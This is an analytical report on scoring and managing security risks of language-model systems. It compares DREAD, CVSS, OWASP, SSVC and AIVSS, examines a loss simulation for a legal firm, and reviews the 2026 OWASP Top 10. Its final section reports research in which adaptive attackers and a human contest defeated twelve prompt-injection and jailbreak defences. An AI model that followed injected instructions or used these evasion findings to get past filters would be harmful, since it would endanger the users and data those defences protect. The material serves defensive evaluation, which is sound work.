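In DREAD, damage varied by less than 10% within five of the seven attack types, and nearly all damage scores were 7, 8 or 9. Discoverability scores were mostly 5 or 6. Exploitability and affected users varied by about 10%. Reproducibility distinguished attacks better. It varied by 17.64% among white-box jailbreaks and by a reported 21.06% among prompt injections, although the published scores for prompt injection give only 14.8%.

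Bahar and Wazan calculated entropy for CVSS within each attack type. The next table shows entropy recalculated with the same formula for all 56 attacks together.

| CVSS factor | Ratings of the 56 attacks | Entropy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 55 network, 1 local | 0.13 | 2 |
| Attack complexity | 29 low, 27 high | 1.00 | 1 |
| Privileges required | 49 none, 7 low | 0.54 | 1.58 |
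| User interaction | 50 none, 6 required | 0.49 | 1 |
| Scope | 34 changed, 22 unchanged | 0.97 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 31 low, 16 high, 9 none | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Integrity | 35 high, 19 none, 2 low | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Availability | 56 none | 0 | 1.58 |

Attack complexity divides the attacks almost evenly, and Bahar and Wazan also consider it the most useful CVSS factor. They consider scope less useful because it doesn't vary within four of the attack types. But it varies almost as much as it can between types. It is rated "changed" for all sixteen extraction and inference attacks and "unchanged" for all eight evasion attacks. Confidentiality also differs mainly between types. Both factors would therefore inform a defender's choice between working on data extraction and working on evasion. Choosing between types is often more practical than choosing between individual attacks, since one countermeasure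 may cover several attacks of the same type.

In the OWASP Risk Rating, the attackers' skill, motive and opportunity varied by less than 10% within most types, while the ratings for non-compliance and privacy mattered mainly for extraction, inference and poisoning. Bahar and Wazan report that the ten-point scale produces more variation than CVSS, especially for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Part of this variation comes from the statistic used, the coefficient of variation, which is larger when the mean is small. For evasion, the availability scores are two zeros and six ones, with a coefficient of 58%, while the reproducibility scores above range from 6 to 9, with a coefficient of only 17.6%.

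SSVC separated the attacks least. By the study's count, 53 of the 56 had a proof of concept. Most could run automatically and promised a large reward, and most received the highest ratings for public safety. The final ratings, counted from the published scores, look like this:

| System | Final ratings |
|---|---|
| DREAD | 22 Medium, 34 High |
| CVSS | 22 Medium, 32 High, 2 Critical |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 13 Medium, 29 High, 14 Critical |
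| SSVC | 1 Defer, 8 Scheduled, 47 Immediate |

A supplier with 47 urgent repairs would still have to decide which to make first. The OWASP Risk Rating distinguishes the attack types more clearly. It rates seven of the eight poisoning attacks Critical, but none of the jailbreaks or evasion attacks. However, Bahar and Wazan define skill as the expertise an attack needs, so poisoning gets a higher likelihood because it is difficult. This is the same reversal as in the university case.

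DREAD and CVSS each rate 34 attacks High or above, but only 24 attacks are in both groups. Two groups of that size chosen at random would share about 21. A defender who started with these attacks would therefore get a substantially different list from each system, even though the same three models supplied all the scores.

### Why the scores varied so little

Some of the uniformity comes from the choice of attacks. None of the seven types aims to overload or disable a system, so it's unsurprising that availability never varied. Nearly every attack has a proof of concept because Bahar and Wazan found it in a research paper. SSVC's question about exploitation would help distinguish the attacks once criminals adopted some of them and not others. A factor that is constant across attacks on online models can also help a company compare those attacks with flaws in its printers or laptops.

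The study also scores attack methods without specifying a target system. An assessor who doesn't know what the model can read and do has to imagine a typical case, and typical cases resemble each other. The score for a specific attack can be very different from the score for the general method. Indirect prompt injection scored 5.9 under CVSS in the study, whereas Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a specific instance of it, 9.3.

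The language models are another possible cause. All three probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not equivalent to three independent experts. Averaging also pulls unusual scores towards the middle. For one jailbreak that uses images, the models scored damage at 6, 5 and 8, and the final score was 6. At least some of the variation exists because the researchers requested it. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP scores, they asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed three factors by one point each.

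The study accidentally includes a paper on leaks of personal information twice, once as an extraction attack and once as an inference attack. The models gave it identical DREAD and CVSS scores both times. In the OWASP Risk Rating, five factors differed by one point, enough to make the rating High in one case and Critical in the other.

Bahar and Wazan propose that future systems have more levels per factor and include success rates, the type of model and harms such as misinformation. Success rates would add information if assessors count repeated attempts, as Bahar and Wazan recommend. More levels would increase the variation but might not improve the ranking. For example, choosing each factor's score at random from 1 to 10 would give a coefficient of variation of about 52%, far above any they found in DREAD.

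Human ratings could help distinguish between these explanations. Several experts would independently score the same attacks, using the same description of a system. If the experts agreed and their scores varied more across attacks than the models' scores did, the models would be the likely cause of the clustering. If the experts' scores clustered too, the cause would be the scale or the choice of attacks, and adding some very different attacks would help show which. If the experts disagreed, the factors would need clearer definitions.

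Checking whether a ranking is right would require data on which attacks people used against real systems, how often they succeeded and what the victims lost. A rating system with few distinct scores could match that data better than one with widely spread scores, if the few differences it showed were correct.

### OWASP's score for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which is for agents, adds some of the missing context. OWASP published version 0.8 in March 2026, and it was still current in July, according to Westcott's *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (2026). AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1.

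| Factor | When the agent scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad and powerful tools, such as access to databases |
| Language | Prompts in ordinary language directly control its plans and tools |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions |
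| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or permissions while running |
| Multi-agent | It works with other agents in complex arrangements |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The score then follows from two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

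AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no countermeasures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification score 1 each, autonomy scores 0.5, and the rest score 0, for a sum of 6.5. With a proof of concept and no countermeasures,

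Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, reported as 7.1

This moves the flaw from Low to High. OWASP treats such a large increase as a sign that the owner should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before addressing the technical flaw. This is sensible advice, and AIVSS lowers the score when changes limit an agent, unlike the scoring rules in the university and hospital cases.

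The High rating depends on the self-modification score, though. OWASP scores self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal, but OWASP's scoring guide reserves a 1 for agents that can change tools or control flow, or run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration scores 0.5. With that score, the result would be 6.7, which is Medium.

### What the uplift does to a ranking

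Without countermeasures, and with *s* for the sum of factors divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the formula becomes

AIVSS = 10*s* + (1 − *s*) × CVSS

In the example, *s* is 0.63, so if two flaws have the same factors and their CVSS scores differ by one point, their final scores differ by 0.37 points. The scores of an agent's flaws get closer together as the agent becomes more capable.

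The CVSS scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four levels from Low to Critical. Their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The coefficient of variation falls from 31% to 9%, about the value at which Bahar and Wazan judged most DREAD factors unsuitable. Apart from ties created by rounding, only one pair of examples changes order, although OWASP expects the uplift to reorder flaws significantly. Both flaws in that pair are Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same level as equal.

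The ten examples are serious risks in capable agents, so high scores are unsurprising. AIVSS may be better at comparing the same flaw in different settings. In an invented example, a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 in both of the estate agency's systems, with factor sums of 2 for the public page and 6 for the email assistant. With a proof of concept, AIVSS would give the flaw 6.0 on the public page and 7.9 in the email assistant, which puts the assistant first.

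But the uplift can barely change a score that is already high. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker uses an agent's code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The attack scores 9.4 in CVSS and 9.9 in AIVSS. Changing the tools factor from 1 to 0 leaves the AIVSS score at 9.9. To show the benefit of removing the tools, an assessor would also have to lower the CVSS score, because CVSS measures the harm to other systems.

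The mitigation factor is also crude. No flaw with strong countermeasures can score above 6.7, and no countermeasure can lower a score by more than about a third. OWASP calls the factor's lower limit provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their countermeasures work.

Westcott, head of threat research at the security company Spektion, thinks most organisations can't yet use AIVSS effectively. Spektion sells software that monitors programs while they run, so it has a commercial interest in the alternative he favours. He points out that the assessor needs detailed knowledge of the agent and has to rescore it whenever its risk changes. He counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, a company would have had to repeat each assessment at least 15 times. The 3% is his assumption, but any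 company whose supplier changes the agent this often will have difficulty keeping its scores up to date. His claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE entry is less convincing, because OWASP's own examples are hypothetical scenarios without one.

### Testing the score against outcomes

OWASP's hypothetical examples show how to calculate an AIVSS score from factor values that assessors choose by judgement. They can't show that AIVSS predicts exploitation or loss better than CVSS does. For a proper comparison, researchers would score a large set of real flaws in agents with both systems as the flaws became public. After a year or so, they would check which flaws attackers had used and what the victims had lost. The extra work of using AIVSS would be justified if its highest-scoring flaws accounted for more of the attacks and losses than the same number of flaws ranked highest by CVSS. A company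 should ask for this evidence before it replaces its current way of ranking flaws with AIVSS.

Even after a successful test, AIVSS would be closer to a severity score than to a risk score. Its threat multiplier reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw, but not how likely a particular company is to be attacked within a year. Its measure of impact comes from the CVSS base score, which isn't in money, so a company can't weigh it against the cost of a countermeasure.

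## A legal advisory firm's estimate of its losses

ThreatFinderAI, an open-source tool from researchers at the University of Zurich and Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus, starts with a diagram of a system and ends with an estimate of losses in Swiss francs. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool's developers tried it with a legal advisory company that was considering a language model.

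### From ten assets to two threats

The company writes objection letters for its customers. An advisor examines each case, and an assistant then fills in a template with details of the customer and the case. The company wanted to know whether a language model could fill in the template instead. It already kept its customer data in a cloud database. The case files would come from a commercial service, and a second cloud provider would run the model.

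The researchers and an expert from the company chose the confidentiality of customer data as the main goal. They gave less weight to the accuracy of the letters, because the advisor would check each one, and to outages, because staff could still write letters by hand. A cloud specialist then drew the proposed system with ThreatFinderAI's symbols, each of which represents a type of asset. The tool looked up these assets in the AI Exchange, an OWASP catalogue of threats and countermeasures, and the team narrowed down the results.

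| Stage | What remained | Why the rest dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the diagram | 10 | – |
| Assets that bear on confidentiality | 4 (customer information, case files, text sent to the model, text it returns) | They didn't match the main goal |
| Threats to the confidentiality of data | 6 | – |
| Threats while the system is in use | 3 | The company would not train a model on customer data |
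| Threats the company prioritised | 2 | Theft from the customer database was already a known risk |

One of the two remaining threats was that customer data could leak through the prompt. The tool suggested removing or anonymising personal details, controlling access to customer information and encrypting the connection. The other threat was that the model's answer could contain sensitive or copyrighted text. The tool suggested filtering sensitive fields, monitoring and storing the answers, and having a person review them. The company considered all of these measures feasible but not perfect. The anonymising software could still miss a customer's name, and the reviewer could overlook copyrighted text from the case files.

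Neither of these remaining risks requires an attacker. The case files come from outside and go into the prompt, so one of them could contain planted instructions, as the email did in EchoLeak. The team gave them less attention because they belong to another business, but a file can carry an injection no matter who owns it. Setting aside theft from the customer database is also questionable, since the new system would read from it and could give an attacker another way in.

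In a separate experiment, von der Assen and colleagues asked seven people without security expertise to recreate an expert threat model of a healthcare platform. Four found all the relevant threats. This is encouraging for the tool's list of threats, but the experiment did not test the tool's loss estimates.

### How the simulation works

When an event can happen more than once, the expected loss is the average number of events in a period multiplied by the average loss per event. Nobody at the company is likely to know either number exactly, so ThreatFinderAI asks for ranges: the lowest and highest number of events, the lowest and highest loss per event, and how confident the expert is in each range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random draws to generate many possible outcomes:

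1. It fits a Poisson distribution to the number of events. This distribution describes how many independent events happen in a period if their average rate stays constant.
2. It fits a lognormal distribution to the loss per event. This distribution has no negative values and a long tail of large losses.
3. It draws from both distributions to get one possible total loss, and repeats this 100,000 times.
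4. It reports three values from the results. The optimistic value is the total that 20% of the runs stay below. Half the runs stay below the "expected" value, and 80% stay below the pessimistic one.

The tool also draws a loss exceedance curve, which shows the share of runs in which the total loss exceeded each amount. An owner can use it to find, for example, the chance of losing more than the company has in the bank.

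Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a fine would be between CHF 10,000 and CHF 100,000. A common way to fit the lognormal distribution leaves 5% of fines below this range and 5% above it. The median fine is then √(10,000 × 100,000), or about CHF 31,600. The mean is higher, about CHF 40,400, because a few large fines pull it up. Both are well below the range's midpoint of CHF 55,000.

The simulation calculates the losses implied by the expert's ranges. Running it 100,000 times reduces the random error in the calculation, but doesn't make guessed frequencies any more accurate.

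### The company's figures

The estimates cover ten years and describe the risk that remains after the countermeasures.

| Scenario | Events in ten years | Loss per event (CHF) | Confidence | Optimistic (CHF) | "Expected" (CHF) | Pessimistic (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 90% | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Loss of customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 90% | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
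| Legal dispute over copyright | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 95% | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Von der Assen and colleagues call the estimates expert-based and say they took Swiss privacy law and an insurance product into account. They don't explain who chose the numbers or on what basis. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because data on AI risks is lacking.

The results don't seem to follow from the estimates. All three pessimistic values are higher than the largest number of events multiplied by the largest loss. For the legal dispute, that product is CHF 300,000, and the pessimistic value is CHF 582,141. The ranges aren't strict limits, so some runs should exceed them, but it would be surprising if a fifth of the runs went this far.

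The published median loss for the legal dispute, CHF 292,027, is even harder to explain. If the company is 95% confident of having at most one dispute in ten years, the matching Poisson distribution has a mean of 0.36 disputes and a 70% chance of none. More than half of the runs should therefore have no loss, which would make the median zero. The next table shows all three scenarios recalculated, with each confidence level treated as the probability of staying within the range and the losses fitted as in the example of the fine above.

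| Scenario | Average number of events in ten years | Chance of no event | Average total loss in ten years (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 1.10 | 33% | 45,000 |
| Loss of customers | 3.15 | 4% | 794,000 |
| Legal dispute over copyright | 0.36 | 70% | 88,000 |

Von der Assen and colleagues don't explain how the tool turns a range and a confidence level into an average rate, so the cause of the difference is unclear. They published the source code, which a company could check before relying on the results. Losing customers is by far the largest risk in both versions, so their main conclusion still holds.

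The paper also describes the results as annualised, although the estimates cover ten years. If the published figures are totals for the decade, the middle value for lost customers is about CHF 182,000 a year. If they are annual figures, it is about CHF 1.82 million a year. The difference could decide whether a small company goes ahead.

The three scenarios are also connected. One failure to anonymise a letter could both lead to a fine and drive customers away. Simulating these two losses separately gives the right average total but understates the chance of a very bad decade.

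Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that the system could pose a strategic risk unless the company decides how much risk it will accept. They suggest letting customers choose between a partly automated service and a more expensive one that relies entirely on experts. Customers who had agreed to the partly automated service might be less likely to leave after a mistake. But the study doesn't estimate the losses without the countermeasures or the working time the model would save. So the company can't tell from it what the anonymising software is worth, or whether the project would pay for itself.

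### When the average misleads

An invented example with the estate agency shows how such a comparison would work. Suppose the agency's email assistant can cause at most one incident a year, with these possible losses:

| Outcome in one year | Chance | Loss | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 90% | €0 | €0 |
| A few tenants' details leak | 8% | €20,000 | €1,600 |
| Many tenants' details leak | 1.9% | €200,000 | €3,800 |
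| The whole archive leaks | 0.1% | €5,000,000 | €5,000 |

The expected loss is €10,400 a year, and almost half of it comes from a one-in-a-thousand event. The firm will usually lose nothing in a year, but occasionally it will lose far more than that average. The exceedance curve shows this better than the average does, with a 10% chance of any loss, a 2% chance of losing at least €200,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing €5,000,000.

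The agency can afford one of two countermeasures, each costing €3,000 a year. A filter would prevent half of all incidents, whatever their size. Moving the archive out of the assistant's reach would limit the loss to €200,000 but would not prevent any incidents.

| Choice | Expected loss | Expected loss avoided | Avoided loss minus cost | Chance of losing €5,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €10,400 | – | – | 0.1% |
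| Filter | €5,200 | €5,200 | €2,200 | 0.05% |
| Move the archive | €5,600 | €4,800 | €1,800 | 0 |

Both measures are worth their cost, and the filter saves an average of €400 a year more than moving the archive, after costs. But many owners would sensibly move the archive instead, because a loss of €5,000,000 would bankrupt the agency, while a few hundred euros a year makes little difference to it. The average does not reflect this because it gives every euro the same weight.

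The average also depends heavily on the chance of the largest leak, which is the figure the agency knows least about. Nobody could tell from experience whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in 500. At one in 500, the expected loss would rise to about €15,400. Moving the archive would then avoid €9,600 a year and the filter only €7,700, so even the comparison of averages would favour moving the archive.

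ThreatFinderAI's optimistic, expected and pessimistic values are percentiles, and all three would be €0 in this example, with or without a countermeasure, because at least 90% of years have no incident. An owner who looked only at those figures would conclude that there was nothing to protect against.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 OWASP Top 10

A company can take the frequencies in such an estimate from its own records, other organisations' incidents or expert judgement. If it hasn't installed its system yet, only the last two are available. The 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications combines those two sources, but it ranks kinds of risk and doesn't estimate how often they occur.

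Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' votes. In 2026 the votes reportedly counted for 75% of the ranking and incident records for 25%. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that cites the list's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) gives the same weights and also puts the final number at 6,639. OWASP's announcement and the guide's download page (OWASP, 2026) both confirm that the project tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents, but neither gives the weights or the number of records.

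The project's leaders gave the incidents less weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. The table shows the resulting ranks and the reported differences between votes and incidents. The ranks come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and SC Media lists the same order.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
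| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in the votes, but outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Agree |
| 3 | Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | Largely agree |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | – |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | – |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | Practitioners' concern about costs drove the rise |
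| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom in the votes, near the top on incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | – |

The reported weights aren't enough to reproduce this order. If the project had simply averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least

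0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure was second on both measures, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. The project presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so a large lead in votes could make up for a low incident count.

The guide attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach the public databases. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working. That is possible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice the attacks, if criminals had easier ways to steal data, or if databases recorded an injection under its result, such as disclosure. Comparing organisations would help separate these explanations. If defences were the reason, organisations with weak defences should suffer noticeably more injections than similar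 ones with strong defences.

Votes and incidents may also measure different things. Incident records reflect the risk that remains after organisations have defended themselves, while a practitioner may vote for a risk because it takes so much work to contain. The low incident count therefore doesn't show that a company can safely stop filtering prompts, because it was recorded while many companies were filtering them.

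The legal advisory company gave less attention to the accuracy of its letters because an advisor would read them. But the incident records suggest that wrong but plausible answers cause trouble more often than practitioners expect, so the company should at least check how reliably its advisors catch errors in a fluent letter. A missed error could harm a customer even if no data leaked.

### From incident counts to one company's risk

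Public records miss many incidents. An attack like EchoLeak can go unnoticed, and a company that notices a leak may prefer to settle the matter quietly. A new European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as aimed at something other than incidents caused by agents with too much power, so it may reveal little about them.

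Incident databases can also include events in which nobody lost anything. A vulnerability database lists flaws such as EchoLeak, whether or not anyone has exploited them. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public collection, openly counts disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as incidents. It also includes an entry for each probe in Garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. Such a collection is useful for learning which attacks are possible, but it can grow when Garak adds a probe, even if attacks haven't become more common.

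A company cannot work out its probability of suffering an incident from incident records alone, however accurate they are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 600 of the 6,000 incidents recorded in a year are disclosures of private data. A recorded incident then has a 10% chance of being a disclosure. To estimate the chance that a company will have a disclosure, an analyst also needs to know how many systems were in use and how many disclosures went unrecorded.

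| Systems in use | Every disclosure recorded | One in ten recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.6% a year | 6% a year |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06% a year | 0.6% a year |

The same 600 records are consistent with average rates that differ by a factor of 100. The table assumes that no system has more than one disclosure a year. Disclosures' share of the records can also change when the risk does not. If other kinds of incident became half as common, disclosures would rise from 10% to about 18% of the records, even if their number stayed the same. A particular company may differ greatly from the average. For example, a model that drafts letters for an advisor to check has fewer ways to disclose data than an agent that can send email.

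An insurer's claims would be better evidence in one respect, because the insurer knows how many customers it covers and how much it paid each one. But claims leave out losses that the policy excludes or that are too small to claim, and an insurer has little reason to share the details with its competitors.

The number of fines the legal advisory company receives each year depends on how many letters it writes, how often the anonymising software misses a name, and how often a missed name leads to a fine. The company knows the first number and can test the second on old letters before it connects the model, but it would have to estimate the third by judgement alone. If the software made no mistakes in 300 letters, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. For a company that writes 1,000 letters a year, that would mean up to about ten failures.

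When a frequency remains unknown, an owner can calculate how high it would have to be for a countermeasure to pay. Moving the estate agency's archive costs €3,000 a year and reduces the largest possible loss by €4,800,000. It pays for itself on average if the chance of that loss is at least

€3,000 / €4,800,000 = 0.0625% a year

or one in 1,600. The agency still has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than this, but it no longer needs an exact figure. If the chance might be only one in 10,000, the agency could still choose to pay, as it does when it insures its office against fire.

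## Twelve defences tested by attackers who adapt to them

The cost comparison assumed that the estate agency's filter would prevent half of all incidents. A company buying a real filter needs a figure from a test, and that figure depends heavily on who attacks the filter. The developers of many defences have reported attack success rates close to zero. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations retested twelve such defences with attackers who kept revising their attempts, and the attack success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

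### Sixteen defences in one table

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal divide sixteen defences into two groups in their 2025 survey. The ten preventive defences change the model or its input so that an attack no longer works. Retokenization, for example, splits a prompt into smaller fragments than usual, which can disrupt a string of characters an attacker carefully tuned. The six detection defences look for signs of an attack. One flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

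Their coverage table matches each defence with the attacks it addresses and rates its effectiveness. The version below counts the defences for each attack.

| Attack | Preventive defences | Detection defences | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5 | 3 | Retokenization |
| Jailbreaking | 4 | 1 | Retokenization, SmoothLLM |
| Adversarial input (text tuned to cause an error) | 3 | 0 | Retokenization |
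| Backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in training) | 2 | 2 | Fine-tuning on clean data |
| Data poisoning | 0 | 1 | Anomaly detection |
| Gradient leakage | 1 | 0 | None |
| Data extraction | 0 | 1 | None |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 1 | 0 | Differential privacy |
| Embedding inversion | 1 | 0 | Dimensional masking |
| Model inversion (inferring private details of the training data) | 0 | 0 | None |

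Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal conclude that only a handful of defences are highly effective. Five of the sixteen have a High rating and ten a Moderate one. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record affects the result much, has a High rating against membership inference but a Low one against gradient leakage.

A defender would start from the attack. The estate agency is worried about prompt injection, so it has eight candidate defences. It can rule out any it can't install, which may include retokenization, since a company that rents a model often can't control how the supplier splits the text. For the rest, the agency has to look up the original tests, because a filled cell means only that somebody has proposed the defence for that attack and that the two authors found the case for it plausible. It doesn't show how many attacks the defence stopped, on which model, how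 hard the attacker tried, or how much ordinary work the defence disrupted.

The ratings don't fill this gap. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal call a defence highly effective if its developers can make it as sophisticated as the attacker requires, so the rating describes its potential. For example, they rate anomaly detection High against poisoning, provided the detection techniques are advanced enough. An empty cell in their table doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, either. Their survey describes systems that check a model's answer for harmful content, which would seem to help against jailbreaks, but the table lists such checks only under prompt injection. *LLM in the Middle* also maps defences to attacks and adds the phase of development in which to apply each one. This helps with planning, but the original tests still matter.

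### The twelve defences and the new tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose defences from four families.

| Family | How it works | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text or markers that keep the model to its real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
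| Filtering | Uses a separate model to check text for signs of an attack | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't foresee | Data Sentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend against prompt injection. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent uses tools to do office tasks and encounters planted injections. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no injections.

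Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attacker and a public contest. The automated attackers proposed an attack, observed how the defended system responded, and revised the attack. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed rather than trying them all. They followed the original paper's test procedure and checked the successes by hand.

Most of the injection defences were tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In each scenario, an attacking language model could query the defended system up to 800 times to find a successful injection. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score. More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool use, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

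On the tests outside AgentDojo, the automated attackers succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The next table shows AgentDojo results for two of the models tested with the defences. "Fixed" is the success rate of a standard attack included in AgentDojo, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the automated search. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

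| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
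| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign is missing from the table because it is a specially trained model. The attack success rate against it rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% with the search.

As a group, the human attackers did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, but two others who attempted them all did worse than the search.

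These figures count a scenario as lost once anybody succeeds. The success rates per submission are much lower. With MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of the contest submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Both measures are correct, but a company that reads 2.4% as its chance of suffering a successful attack would greatly underestimate its risk if the attacker can keep trying.

The success rates per submission also depend on who took part. Submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of the six models in the contest, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is poor evidence that Spotlighting helps attackers, because participants' skill and effort varied and each defence faced only one pair of tasks.

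### Where the defences differed

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the tests differed. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because the defences faced the same scenarios, except for some that the researchers excluded for Protect AI. PIGuard was the hardest to defeat when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an attack success rate of 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. The prompting defences barely affected ordinary work but gave almost no protection on that model.

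The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini without any defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe they could also reach a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget, but they did not test this.

Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 successful attacks across 80 scenarios. This suggests that prompting defences can help, although the paper states that they provide no improvement over an undefended model. The search was run once per scenario, and the paper reports that its results vary a lot between runs, so the test should be repeated before anyone relies on this difference. The result is still a reason not to treat all twelve defences as equally useless.

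Their comparison of Spotlighting's rates before and after adaptation also needs care. The fixed rate they report "as low as 1%" comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already had a rate of only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the fixed rate was 28%, so the rise to 99% is large but didn't start near zero.

The survey rated delimiters (the category that includes Spotlighting) and sandwich prevention as Moderate against injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, defences with that rating stopped the search in 1% to 5% of scenarios. The twelve defences did not include Retokenization or SmoothLLM, which the survey rated High, so these tests neither support nor contradict those ratings.

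### Fixed and adaptive tests

The legal advisory company could learn something about its next thousand letters from a test on 300 old ones, because letters don't change in response to the software that reads them. Attackers adapt to defences, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, but risk depends on what an attacker would try after those fail.

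The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. With no defence in place, the standard attack never succeeded against this model, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added a filter and tested it only with the standard attack could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, although the filter had contributed nothing to that result.

Fixed tests are still useful. They take few resources to run, and a defence that fails one has a weakness that anybody could exploit with a published attack. A company can also rerun the tests after every update to see whether anything has become worse. But passing is weak evidence that a defence will stop attacks outside the test, especially if the developers trained it on examples similar to those in the test.

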